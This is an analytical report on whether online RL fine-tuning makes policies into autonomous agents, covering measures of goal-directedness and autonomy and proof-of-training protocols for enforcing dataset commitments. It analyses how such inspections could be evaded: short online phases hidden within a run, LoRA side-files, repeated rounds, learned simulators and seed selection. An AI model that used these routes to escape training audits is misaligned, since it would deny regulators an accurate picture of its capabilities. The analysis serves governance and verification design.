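Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what a tool-using agent can do, but their numbers only weakly support such a strong claim. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Combining both kinds of search question gives ten gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The gains were equally large for independent searches, so they don't show that RL helps only where one search depends on another.

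A model that solves a problem 1% of the time would fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time, so the original model may have been able to solve some of the ten "new" problems, though rarely. Zhai and colleagues' own analysis of the mechanism is close to the opposing view. They found that RL gave more weight to strategies the base model already had, and that the main improvement was in how the agent used the information it found.

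Cursor reports that during Composer 2's RL training, a much larger run, both the average score and the best score out of K attempts rose. If RL only concentrated probability on solutions the model already knew, only the average should have risen. The rise in both suggests that the model came to cover more correct solutions, although the best-of-K score at a limited K could also rise because very rare solutions became less rare.

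The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) comes close to a compromise by attributing to RL "a few decisions the base model would not make". A few changed decisions can matter a great deal in a long task, because small gains at each step multiply, as in the robot task with 20 stages. Even if the base model was capable of every step, these gains can determine whether anyone can leave the agent to work alone.

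The evidence currently favours the view that RL mostly brings out existing abilities in mathematics, but the question is still open for long tasks with tools. Either possibility is a problem for a regulator. If RL mostly brings out existing abilities, a committed run can produce a model that needs little further training to become an agent. If RL creates new abilities, tests at the end of the run can't show what the model will be able to do after fine-tuning. Testers who make many attempts at each task would at least detect existing abilities, which a single attempt would usually miss.

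### Agents from fixed examples

Some developers get agentic behavior without any online phase. *LIMI* (2025) trained a model on 78 carefully chosen demonstrations of agentic work. The model scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test of such tasks, while four well-known open-weight models scored between 11.9% and 45.1%. It also outperformed models trained on 10,000 other examples by 53.7% in relative terms.

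LIMI presents this as evidence that agency comes from well-chosen demonstrations and doesn't require large amounts of data. It seems at least as likely that the training drew on abilities the model already had. A model can't learn to program or use a computer from 78 examples, but it can learn from them to keep working on a task until it is done. The result also comes from one benchmark, and a model that has learned one style of working could do less well on tasks that call for another.

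Training on fixed examples can also make a model worse. In the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, imitating 200 expert rollouts reduced the number of problems the model could solve from 77 to 73 when the second search depended on the first. The RL-trained model solved nine of these problems that the imitation model could not, while the imitation model solved only one that the RL-trained model could not. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so this comparison is more convincing than the one with the original model. But Zhai and colleagues built the expert rollouts from the dataset's annotations of which paragraphs contain the answer, and recordings of a capable agent might have worked better as training examples.

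DeepSeek trained six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families by imitation alone, using recordings of a capable model. It had its partly RL-trained model answer each of a large set of questions several times, and kept the correct answers. With other material, these made about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek reports that the six models reasoned better than the standard versions of those models. Most of the examples contain a single question and answer, so they teach reasoning more than tool use.

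A committed dataset could contain all of these examples, as well as the successful Kimi K2 rollouts in Hindsight Hint Distillation. They are practical cases of the gap in the commitment rule, because a new model can learn from them much of what another model learned by trial and reward.

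## When a fine-tuned policy counts as an autonomous agent

Nearly all the results so far are success rates. A higher success rate after an online phase means that a policy has become better at its task. Calling the policy an autonomous agent adds claims about its goals and its independence, and each needs its own evidence.

Skill is how well a policy performs a task, which benchmarks measure. A system is goal-directed if the pursuit of some outcome best explains its behavior, and if that behavior changes when the same outcome requires different actions. Autonomy means acting for long stretches without direction. A chess program that waits for a person to enter every move can be very skilled but have almost no autonomy.

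### Testing for a goal

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares. It chooses to go left or right, and 75% of the time it moves that way. Otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and going left with probability 30%. If someone reverses the odds of where the cheese is and the mouse has a chance to learn this, a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left.

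Applied to RL, this definition is hard to reconcile with the view that online training turns policies into agents. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. They generally don't count the finished policy, because its weights are frozen. They compare it to a thermostat, which would carry on as before if the heater began to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known.

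A policy must do more than react to a new situation to pass this test. A trained robot hand may correct its grip when a pen slips because it has learned what to do in that state. If someone reversed one of the hand's motors, a frozen policy would probably keep sending the old commands, while a policy still in its online phase could learn new ones. The online phase therefore adds a different kind of ability, which the policy loses when that phase ends.

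Language models complicate this test because they can adapt using text they have read, without changing their weights. A coding agent, for example, can read an error message, find that a command no longer works and try another. It could therefore pass the test when it can notice the change. A model that could already do this before the online phase would have passed then too.

#### Putting a number on it

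MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision it is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n)]

The average is over what the system actually does, and n is the number of available actions. π_β models an imperfect goal-seeker that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected value). When β is zero, it acts at random, and when β is very high, it nearly always takes the best action.

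In a simpler version of the example, a mouse without ice walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β gives a model that also does so 80% of the time. That model's average log-probability for the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. MEG doesn't depend on direction, so a mouse that walks away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19.

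A policy's MEG, its score for pursuing a stated goal, can fall even when the policy performs perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for a small grid world, then increased the side length of the goal area from one square to four. MEG fell because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

The measure requires access to the environment and may require too much computation for large systems. It can also miss a goal that nobody thought to test for. It is of very little use for a language model's own text, because any model that always writes the same reply can be described as having the goal of writing that reply.

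Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how much of its existing ability a model uses:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

The full-use score is estimated by testing each part of a task separately. One task was to build the tallest possible two-block tower, using a noisy tool to measure the blocks. Models took repeated measurements when estimating a block's height was the whole task, but every model took fewer when the estimate was the first step of a larger task, and most then chose worse blocks than they could have. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the method is still useful.

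A higher benchmark score after online training can reflect greater skill or fuller use of existing skill, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose random play scores 0, a model scores 30, and separate tests suggest that it could score 60 if it fully used its abilities. Its goal-directedness (GD) is then 30/60, or 0.5. Online training raises its score to 45. If its full-use score is still 60, GD has risen to 0.75 and the model is using more of the ability it already had. If its full-use score has risen to 90, GD is still 0.5 and the whole gain comes from greater skill. Everitt and colleagues leave fine-tuning for goal-directedness to future work.

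#### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. A mouse that walks to the cheese might want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and its behavior in one maze fits all three. They think a score describes how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They also argue that calculating a score quickly becomes intractable when two competing mice each have to guess what the other will do.

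There is probably no single correct number, but comparing a policy's scores before and after fine-tuning doesn't require one. If the goal, the maze and the list of possible actions stay the same, a change in the score means that the behavior fits that goal better or worse, though some other description might fit better still.

### Autonomy as a setting and as a result

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role.

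| Level | User's role | What the user does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plans and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Approves important actions and resolves blockages |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch |

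Under this definition, a developer can change an agent's autonomy without any training, for example by removing a step where the agent asks for permission. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. A program that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has high autonomy.

They propose to measure autonomy with an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the user gives approvals, then advice, then more direct help, until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. This measures something slightly different from their definition, since the help an agent needs depends on its skill. Fine-tuning can reduce the need for help, but the developer still decides how much supervision to keep.

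The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents several scales side by side. On one of them, level 3 means that a person and an AI system collaborate as equals, while the agent leads at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale.

A much older meaning of "autonomy" causes more serious confusion. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. In this sense, an online phase adds autonomy almost by definition. But a policy can learn everything from its own experience and still stop for approval before each action. And even if a dataset commitment prevents autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, the policy may still be able to work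 unsupervised.

### Four cases

The table applies these distinctions to four kinds of policy. The last column lists what the usual benchmark scores leave open.

| Policy | Present before the online phase | Added by the online phase | Not measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand that turns a pen | Most of the skill | More reliable success | Response to changed conditions |
| Maze walker that succeeds a third of the time | Much of the skill and some evidence of a goal | Far fewer wrong turns | Whether it seeks the goal or follows a route |
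| Language model tuned on one kind of puzzle | Much of the ability to solve the puzzles | More frequent correct answers | How much of its ability it uses |
| Coding agent that works for hours | Tool use and some ability to recover from errors | More skill at software tasks | How much help it needs |

Policies trained with Cal-QL and AWAC already scored well on the pen task before any online interaction. A hand that moved at random would hardly ever turn the pen correctly, so even before the online phase, we can predict the trained hand's behavior well by assuming it is trying to do so. Nobody directs the hand during an attempt, either before or after fine-tuning, but each attempt is short and the task never varies. The online phase therefore improves the hand's skill without making it more autonomous.

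Moving the policy from simulation to a physical hand would change its efficacy, or power to affect its surroundings, more than fine-tuning did. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate efficacy from 0 to 5. A system with limited impact gets 1 in a simulation and 3 in a physical environment, even if its weights are the same.

Suppose a policy reaches the goal of the maze in a third of its attempts, and the maze has ten junctions with two exits each, where any wrong turn means failure. The policy must choose correctly about 90% of the time at each junction, since 0.896¹⁰ is about one third. A random walker would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. If we treat every junction as a separate choice, like the mouse's, the MEG is 0.36 per junction out of a possible 0.69. An online phase that raises the success rate to 95% increases the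 MEG to 0.66, so more than half of the evidence for a goal was present before that phase began.

A high MEG doesn't rule out a memorised route. If the goal was always in the same corner during training, the policy may walk to that corner even after the goal moves. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model that moved through grid mazes described in text. They rotated and reflected the mazes and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance, which is good evidence that the model wasn't just repeating a route.

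Arghal and colleagues also placed a useless key in some mazes. The model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. A benchmark of success rate would barely have revealed this, because the model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time. They also recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the goal, and they argue that behavior alone is not enough to identify what a system pursues. A similar test on a maze walker before and after online fine-tuning would show whether the fine-tuning makes it better at finding the goal or only at following a route.

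In the one-example experiment described earlier, much of the gain seemed to come from the model finishing with a readable answer. On Everitt and colleagues' measure, this could count as a rise in goal-directedness, because the model makes better use of ability it already had. But the model may only have learned a formatting habit. Testing it on an unrelated task that needs persistence, such as rebuilding a tower that keeps falling down, would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment involves little autonomy, since the model receives a question, writes an answer and stops.

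The coding agent is the strongest case for the word "agent", but most of what makes it strong was there before the online phase. Kimi K2.5 could already use tools when Cursor began to train it. The software around the model lets it keep working, and the developer decides when it must ask for permission. Running for hours is weak evidence by itself, because a slow agent can spend hours on a job that takes a person ten minutes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured against the time people need, as a proxy for the complexity of its goals.

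Fine-tuning can still greatly increase how long such an agent can work unsupervised. If a job takes 200 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 13% of jobs. At 99.9%, it finishes about 82%. In an assisted evaluation, the first agent might need regular advice and the second only occasional approvals. Composer 2's benchmark scores are consistent with such an improvement, but they measure success, not how much help the agent needed.

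### Whether the offline policy was an agent already

Online fine-tuning doesn't turn a policy that wasn't an agent into one under either Russell and Norvig's definition or Kenton and colleagues'. Russell and Norvig's broad definition covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, so it includes the pen-turning hand before its online phase, and also a thermostat. Kenton and colleagues' stricter definition generally excludes a frozen robot policy both before and after fine-tuning.

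The objection is correct, but it matters less than it seems to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue for graded scales because a rule that treats all agents alike will burden harmless systems or leave dangerous ones with too little supervision. Differences of degree can also decide whether a system is usable. A maze walker that succeeds a third of the time is useless for a job that requires solving ten mazes in a row, because it does so only about once in 59,000 tries. One that succeeds 95% of the time does so in about 60% of tries.

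However, this reply also weakens the case for singling out the online phase. If the degree of autonomy is what matters, offline training can add just as much, and so can a new tool or the removal of an approval step. A regulator would need a reason to think the online phase adds more than these do, or adds something harder to detect.

### Which claims the scores support

The benchmark results are evidence that a short online phase can make a policy much more reliable at a task it has trained on. A more reliable policy probably also needs less supervision on long tasks, but the experiments covered so far did not measure this directly.

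These results don't support the claim that the online phase gave a policy a goal it had lacked, or that it turned a passive tool into something that works independently. To show either, a tester would need to change what the policy's actions do, estimate how much of its ability it uses, and record how much help it needs, both before and after fine-tuning. These tests are fairly easy to run on a coding agent, since a tester can rename a command or refuse an approval in a copy of the software. On a robot, each changed condition requires more hardware time and more resets.

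## What a dataset commitment certifies and where it stops

Tests of goals and autonomy measure what a policy does but can't show how it learned to do it, so that evidence has to come from the training run. A published root isn't enough, because the developer could commit to one dataset and train on another, as Reuel and colleagues point out. A proof of training data is meant to address this by tying a set of weights to the data they were trained on.

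### From a dataset to a set of weights

In the protocol of Choi and colleagues, a developer tries to convince an inspector that the final weights came from training on dataset D. A government that checked every model by repeating its whole training run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. The repeated runs would also not match the originals exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences. The protocol has four steps and replaces full repetition with tests that need less computation.

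1. **Fix the seed.** The developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes together, adds a 32-bit number s_rand of its own choice, and hashes the result:

   s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here H is the hash function and ∘ joins strings end to end. Publicly known random generators turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document produces unrelated starting weights and an unrelated order.
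2. **Save checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one moment in the run. In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The developer gives the inspector the checkpoints, the data and the training code.
3. **Test memorisation.** The inspector checks whether each checkpoint fits the data that the developer says came just before it.
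4. **Re-run chosen segments.** The inspector starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data claimed for the next segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint, allowing for hardware noise. The inspector chooses some segments at random and adds any that look suspicious, for example because the weights moved unusually far.

The memorisation test relies on a habit of neural networks that Choi and colleagues appear to have been the first to document. A model fits the data it has just seen slightly too well, and the effect then fades. For a document d and weights W, they define

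M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.30 at two neighbouring checkpoints, while the loss on a certain document falls from 3.30 to 3.20. Its memorisation has jumped from 0 to 0.10, which suggests that the model trained on it between the two checkpoints. The held-out documents come from the end of the shuffled order, so the developer can't pick them.

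A sample of documents gives much stronger evidence than a single one. If the developer has lied about the order, about half of the documents claimed for a segment should show a jump above the median for the whole dataset. The probability that at least 65 out of 100 would do so by luck is about 0.2%. The inspector can also put an upper bound on how much of the claimed data the developer secretly skipped. Suppose 10% of held-out documents have a jump below some threshold. If only 5% of the claimed documents fall below it, the developer can have skipped at most half of them, apart from sampling error.

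Checking can take as little as 1.3% of the training compute, which is the protocol's best-known figure. The inspector makes four loss calculations for each document in a 1% sample, and each calculation takes about a third of the compute of training on that document, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3. This figure excludes the re-running in step 4. Repeating one of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 experiment would add 5.6% of the training compute.

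Choi and colleagues don't claim that their statistical tests are provably secure. Besides GPT-2, they examined models of up to a billion parameters from the Pythia family, whose creators published the exact order of the training data. Memorisation was clearer in the larger models but weaker near the end of training. Researchers have published attacks on protocols of this kind, and Choi and colleagues expect others to find more.

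The forced random start may be the most useful part of the commitment rule because it prevents a developer from beginning the committed run with weights that have already been through an online phase. Developers can choose s_rand, so they could still train 16 models on the same data, try each one as an agent and release the best. This selects a model by its results, but choosing one of 16 conveys only four bits of information and requires 16 full runs.

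### A signed record of every update

Memorisation can show that a model trained on a given document. It's much worse at showing that the model trained on nothing else, because the inspector can't test documents that the developer never mentioned. Liu and Sharma approach this problem by recording every update. Their system runs a second program alongside the training program, and for each update it writes a record in this order:

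- fingerprints of the weights, of the optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps) and of the batch of data, all taken before the update
- fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state
- a random draw, computed from a hash of everything above and of the previous record
- if the draw selects this update, the result of repeating it from the same starting point

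In the experiments, the draw selected 1% of updates. It happens after the trainer has committed to a result, so the trainer can't behave honestly only when a check is coming. Each record also contains a hash of the previous record and a signature made with a single-use key, so altering an old record breaks the chain of hashes.

Hashing billions of weights after every update would be slow, so Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hash the smaller result. They prove that a change must affect many weights at once to leave this fingerprint the same, so repeating an update exposes such a change more easily. An inspector can also compute the fingerprint of the released weights and look for it in the chain, which connects the record to the finished model.

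An inspector can use the record to check whether a passage was in the training data or absent from it. Confirming absence requires a complete record, with an entry for every change between the starting weights and the final weights. If the record is complete and the passage appears in none of the batches, the model did not train on it. The inspector searches hashes of short stretches of text, so they don't need to see the rest of the data, but the search would presumably miss a paraphrase.

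Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On a 2-billion-parameter model split across two GPUs, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. These results are promising, but they come from short runs, and Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's coding agent, has about 500 times as many parameters as the largest model tested. The fast version also assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter a disguised program running on the trainer's own machines. A stricter version would replace this assumption with a cryptographic proof but add more overhead.

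Unlike the protocol of Choi and colleagues, a training witness (the finished record) does not certify where the starting weights came from. Liu and Sharma left this open so that the system could also cover fine-tuning, and they assume that the inspector can examine the starting weights. A run that began with the weights of a capable agent could therefore receive a valid witness. To support the commitment rule, an inspector would also have to confirm that the run started from random weights and that every batch belongs to a root published in advance.

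### A proof of the fine-tuning itself

Some of the training that matters most for agents happens after the base model is finished. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a protocol for this stage. It proves that a released model came from a public starting model through a declared training program, using only documents from a committed dataset. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it convinces an inspector that the claim is true without revealing the data behind it.

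Before fine-tuning begins, the developer publishes the dataset's root, a hash of the starting model, and a hash of the rules for the run, which include the learning rates and any limits on categories of data. For each step, the developer then proves that the batch belongs to the dataset and that the update follows the declared program. A further procedure folds these proofs into one.

To reduce overhead, the protocol mainly handles LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many as W.

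The main experiments used 200,000 English instruction-response pairs and 120,000 pairs in English and Chinese. Proving each step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. With the stated batch size of 64, one pass over the English set takes 3,125 steps, or about 15 hours of proving at rank 8. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds. The approximations needed for the proof raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2 to 3%. The proof correctly failed when the team deliberately altered the learning rate during a run.

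These figures are self-reported, and the paper doesn't name the language model that was fine-tuned. They look fast compared with VeriLoRA, a similar system that took 122 to 249 seconds per step according to the reference list of *ReplayAudit* (2026), but the two systems may have used different models and hardware. More importantly for agents, the experiments include no reinforcement learning. The paper mentions training on human preferences only as a possible extension, which would still use a fixed dataset of better and worse answers.

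| Protocol | Starting weights | Evidence | Reported cost | Must all the data exist first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choi and colleagues | Random, derived from the data | Statistical tests and re-run segments | 1.3% of training compute, plus re-runs | Yes |
| Liu and Sharma | Any, open to the inspector | Signed record with random re-runs | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory | No |
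| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | A public model | Cryptographic proof of every step | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | Yes |

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a different kind of certificate, which covers a finished model's performance rather than its training history. It proves facts such as the model's loss on texts that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. A proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, regardless of how long the model had been trained. Such a proof could help confirm that a model has or lacks some measurable property. But it can't show whether the model acquired that property from documents or from an online phase, so it can't replace a proof of training data.

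### Training after the certificate

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes such certificates in general as attesting that a certain output came from running a certain program on a certain input. Here the output is one set of weights. If someone fine-tunes the model the next day, the certificate still holds for the old weights but does not cover the new ones.

An inspector who has both the certificate and the new weights would notice that they don't match, since even a tiny change to the weights produces a different hash. So the certificate protects a buyer who insists on the certified file, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making another file or using it without a certificate. A customer who reaches the model only over the internet can't compute the hash, and has to trust the provider or some further proof that the provider is running the certified weights.

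LoRA makes this worse because it freezes the original weights and can store the learned addition in a separate file. Someone could put a base model through an online phase, store everything it learned in that file, and still have a base model that matches its certificate. An inspection therefore has to cover every file the system loads when it runs, including small ones.

### Random checks and short phases

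An online phase could also take place inside the run, between two honest stretches of training. Suppose a run has a million steps and an inspector re-runs 100 of them, chosen at random. A phase of 1,000 steps makes up 0.1% of the run, so the chance that at least one check falls within it is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

This formula also describes the wait for a robot's first success. Reaching a 95% chance would take almost 3,000 checks. The table gives the chance for phases of different lengths.

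| Checks in a million steps | 100-step phase | 1,000-step phase | 10,000-step phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The chance of catching the fine-tuning phase depends on the average number of checks that fall inside it. With an average of 0.1 checks, the phase usually goes undetected. With one, it is caught about 63% of the time, and with ten, it is almost always caught. The bottom row corresponds to the 1% rate that Liu and Sharma used. At that rate, the chance of missing all 1,000 steps is about 0.004%, if repeating a false update reliably exposes it. Their worst-case guarantee is weaker, but when they deliberately corrupted the training data, the system caught the corruption about as often as they had predicted.

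Some of the online phases described earlier were short enough that random checks could miss them. ParaAgent, which trained a small language model to call several tools in parallel, used 128 updates. If those updates were hidden in a million-step run, 100 random checks would have a 1.3% chance of finding any of them, and checking 1% of the steps would have a 72% chance. Choi and colleagues also re-run segments where the weights moved unusually far, but they acknowledge that a modest amount of undeclared data in a small part of the run can escape their tests. Reuel and colleagues list this weakness too.

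An inspector who re-runs a step from the online phase also has to compare its batch with the published root, because a batch of openly declared rollouts passes the re-run. If the online phase begins after the run has ended, the inspector has no chance of finding it, however many steps they check.

### Why reinforcement learning does not fit

The 2023 protocol also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Reuel and colleagues note, because the developer can't compute the seed until all the data exist. This partly suits supporters of the commitment rule. An honest developer can't obtain this certificate for an online phase, so holding one is evidence against such a phase. But the certificate can therefore cover only part of the training of many models that people use. DeepSeek could in principle have obtained one for its V3 base model, but not for R1-Zero, which differs from that base by 10,400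 steps of RL. Requiring a certificate for every released model would prohibit R1-Zero, while requiring one only for base models would leave out the RL stage, which the rule is meant to address.

An inspector who has no record of the RL phase can look for traces of it in the weights. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tries to determine whether a developer used particular questions when fine-tuning a public base model with automatically checkable rewards. The auditor has the released model but not the training logs. Questions that the base model already answered well tend to leave only a weak trace, because the model had little to learn from them. This is a problem for the commitment rule, since an online phase that mainly makes existing abilities more reliable may be the hardest to detect. The auditor also has to guess which questions to test.

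### Borderline cases

Whether some procedures count as training on fixed data or as interaction depends on the definition. The table compares these procedures with an ordinary online phase.

| Procedure | Can one root cover all the data before the first update? | Does the policy in training act? | Does new outside information enter during training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model trained on an earlier policy's rollouts | Yes | No | No |
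| Repeated rounds of collecting and committing | No, each round has its own | Yes, between rounds | Yes, between rounds |
| Practice in a learned simulator | Only the recorded data | Yes, inside the simulator | No |
| Ordinary online phase | No | Yes | Yes |

#### Rollouts from an earlier policy

AWAC's starting data for the pen task contained 525 attempts, 500 of which came from a policy acting in the simulator. A rule that only forbids a model from acting during its own training run would allow these data. A stricter rule that excludes rollouts by any policy trained for the same task would leave only the 25 human demonstrations.

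The narrow definition is easy to check, but it still lets a new model learn from another agent's saved rollouts, which is the gap described earlier. The stricter definition fits the purpose better, but a root can't enforce it, because a document's hash is the same whether a person or a policy produced it. Allen and colleagues note a similar limit in oracles, which are systems that certify where a program got its data. An oracle can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained. Similarly, it could prove that a file came from a certain archive, but not that a human wrote it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a way to enforce a limit on a labelled category, using a 5% limit on medical documents as its example. A developer could set the limit for agents' rollouts to zero, but the proof would only be as reliable as the labels.

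#### Repeated rounds

Choi and colleagues describe an extension for developers who receive their data in instalments. The developer trains on dataset D₁, then receives D₂, computes a new seed from it and continues training from the existing weights. The procedure doesn't require D₂ to come from an outside source, so the model could generate D₂ after training on D₁, then D₃ after training on D₂, and so on. Every dataset would be fixed before the model trained on it, but the process would still be reinforcement learning in rounds.

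The rounds could also be small. The extension requires each dataset to be large enough that nobody can search through its possible orders. A round of 512 rollouts, the number R1-Zero used for a single step, would meet this requirement, since there are more than 10¹⁵⁰ ways to divide them into two equal halves. But the memorisation test would have very little data to work with at that size.

The commitment rule excludes almost nothing if a developer can declare a new run whenever a new dataset arrives. A better definition would treat everything from the first update to random weights until release as one run, covered by a single root published before that update. A developer who wanted another round of feedback would then have to start again from random weights. At the cost of DeepSeek's base model, ten such rounds would come to about $56 million, compared with $202,000 for R1-Zero's whole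 RL phase. This definition makes feedback expensive only if the rollouts have to come from committed models, because a developer who can use rollouts from any agent needs just one new run.

#### Practice in a learned simulator

A developer could train one network on the committed data to predict what follows each action, then train a policy using that network as a simulator. For a robot arm, the simulator would predict the next camera image and whether the grip holds. A pretrained language model can already partly serve as such a simulator, since it predicts a terminal's output.

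This practice adds no new information about the world. The imagined rollouts follow from the committed data, the training code and the random seed, so anyone with all three could in principle recreate them. Yet the policy is still acting, receiving rewards and learning from the results. If the rule is meant to limit what a model can find out, a learned simulator seems acceptable, since the policy can't discover anything that the simulator gets wrong or leaves out. But the simulator is as objectionable as the real environment if the rule is meant to avoid strengthening whatever behavior earns reward.

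Choi and colleagues' protocol excludes training on imagined rollouts, because the rollouts don't exist in advance, and it also excludes methods that train several models together. Liu and Sharma's protocol, by contrast, can record any self-contained update, and it limits the size of the update program so that a developer can't hide a dataset in the code. A simulator that counted as part of the model's weights might stay within that limit, since everything in it would have been learned from declared data.

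An environment written by hand is even harder to exclude through the data. The rules of chess take very little code, and a program can learn by playing against itself, without any recorded games. Its developer could publish the root of an empty dataset and never break the commitment. A rule to exclude such training would have to restrict the training program, by requiring every batch to consist of committed documents and prohibiting any reward computed from the model's own output.

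## Whether the rule must cover fine-tuning after the run

A certificate for a committed run does not cover weights that someone fine-tunes afterwards. How much this matters depends on what the rule is for and how far a short online phase can change the model. The case for extending the rule has four premises:

1. A dataset commitment covers one training run.
2. A short online phase can turn a model from that run into an autonomous agent.
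3. That phase is cheap enough for the developer or other people to carry out.
4. The rule exists to prevent such agents, not merely to describe a run.

If all four are true, the rule fails unless it also governs fine-tuning after the run.

This form of the argument is a reconstruction. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) come closest to making it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, where they conclude that governance focused on training should also cover later improvements, because these are cheap and many people could make them. They were discussing rules for very large training runs, not dataset commitments, but any rule tied to one run misses the improvements made after it.

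### Where the run ends

The best reply to premise 1 is to define the run broadly. If the run lasts from the first update of the randomly initialized weights until release, as the previous section suggested, an online phase before release would break the commitment. But a rule with this definition already covers the developer's fine-tuning before release, so anyone who adopts it has accepted the conclusion for that period. The definition doesn't cover fine-tuning after release, or a model that the developer uses internally and never releases.

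### What a short phase can add

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI as an alternative to agents. Scientist AI would estimate how likely an answer is to be true instead of acting in the world. It would learn from a static dataset with no outside feedback, which is close to what a dataset commitment could show.

Their account of agency supports premise 2. They argue that an AI system can be dangerous in the way they fear only if it has intelligence, affordances (ways to act in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). In their view, a language model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed. Developers usually add goal-directedness afterwards, by training the model to follow instructions and then using RL on human feedback.

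Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the paper, was more hesitant about a related point in an interview with the Center for AI Policy. A system that imitates people very well may need more ability than its imitations show, since predicting what a person will write can be harder than writing it. Cohen thought retraining such a system toward another objective might unlock the extra ability, but he wasn't sure how easy that would be.

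AlphaGo, which Gwern describes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, shows how much an online phase can add. It first learned to predict human moves from a fixed set of recorded games, which a commitment could have covered. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman level. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and the example doesn't show that a *short* online phase is enough.

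Premise 2 should also be worded more modestly, because the evidence in earlier sections supports greater reliability at a task, not a new goal.

#### The objection from narrow skill

A short fine-tuning phase may produce only a specialist. Each of the eight robot tasks in EXPO-FT needed its own training, and Davidson and colleagues note that teaching a language model to use a calculator helps only with arithmetic. If the rule is meant to prevent systems that can pursue almost any goal, a model that has become good at updating customer records is not a serious failure of the rule.

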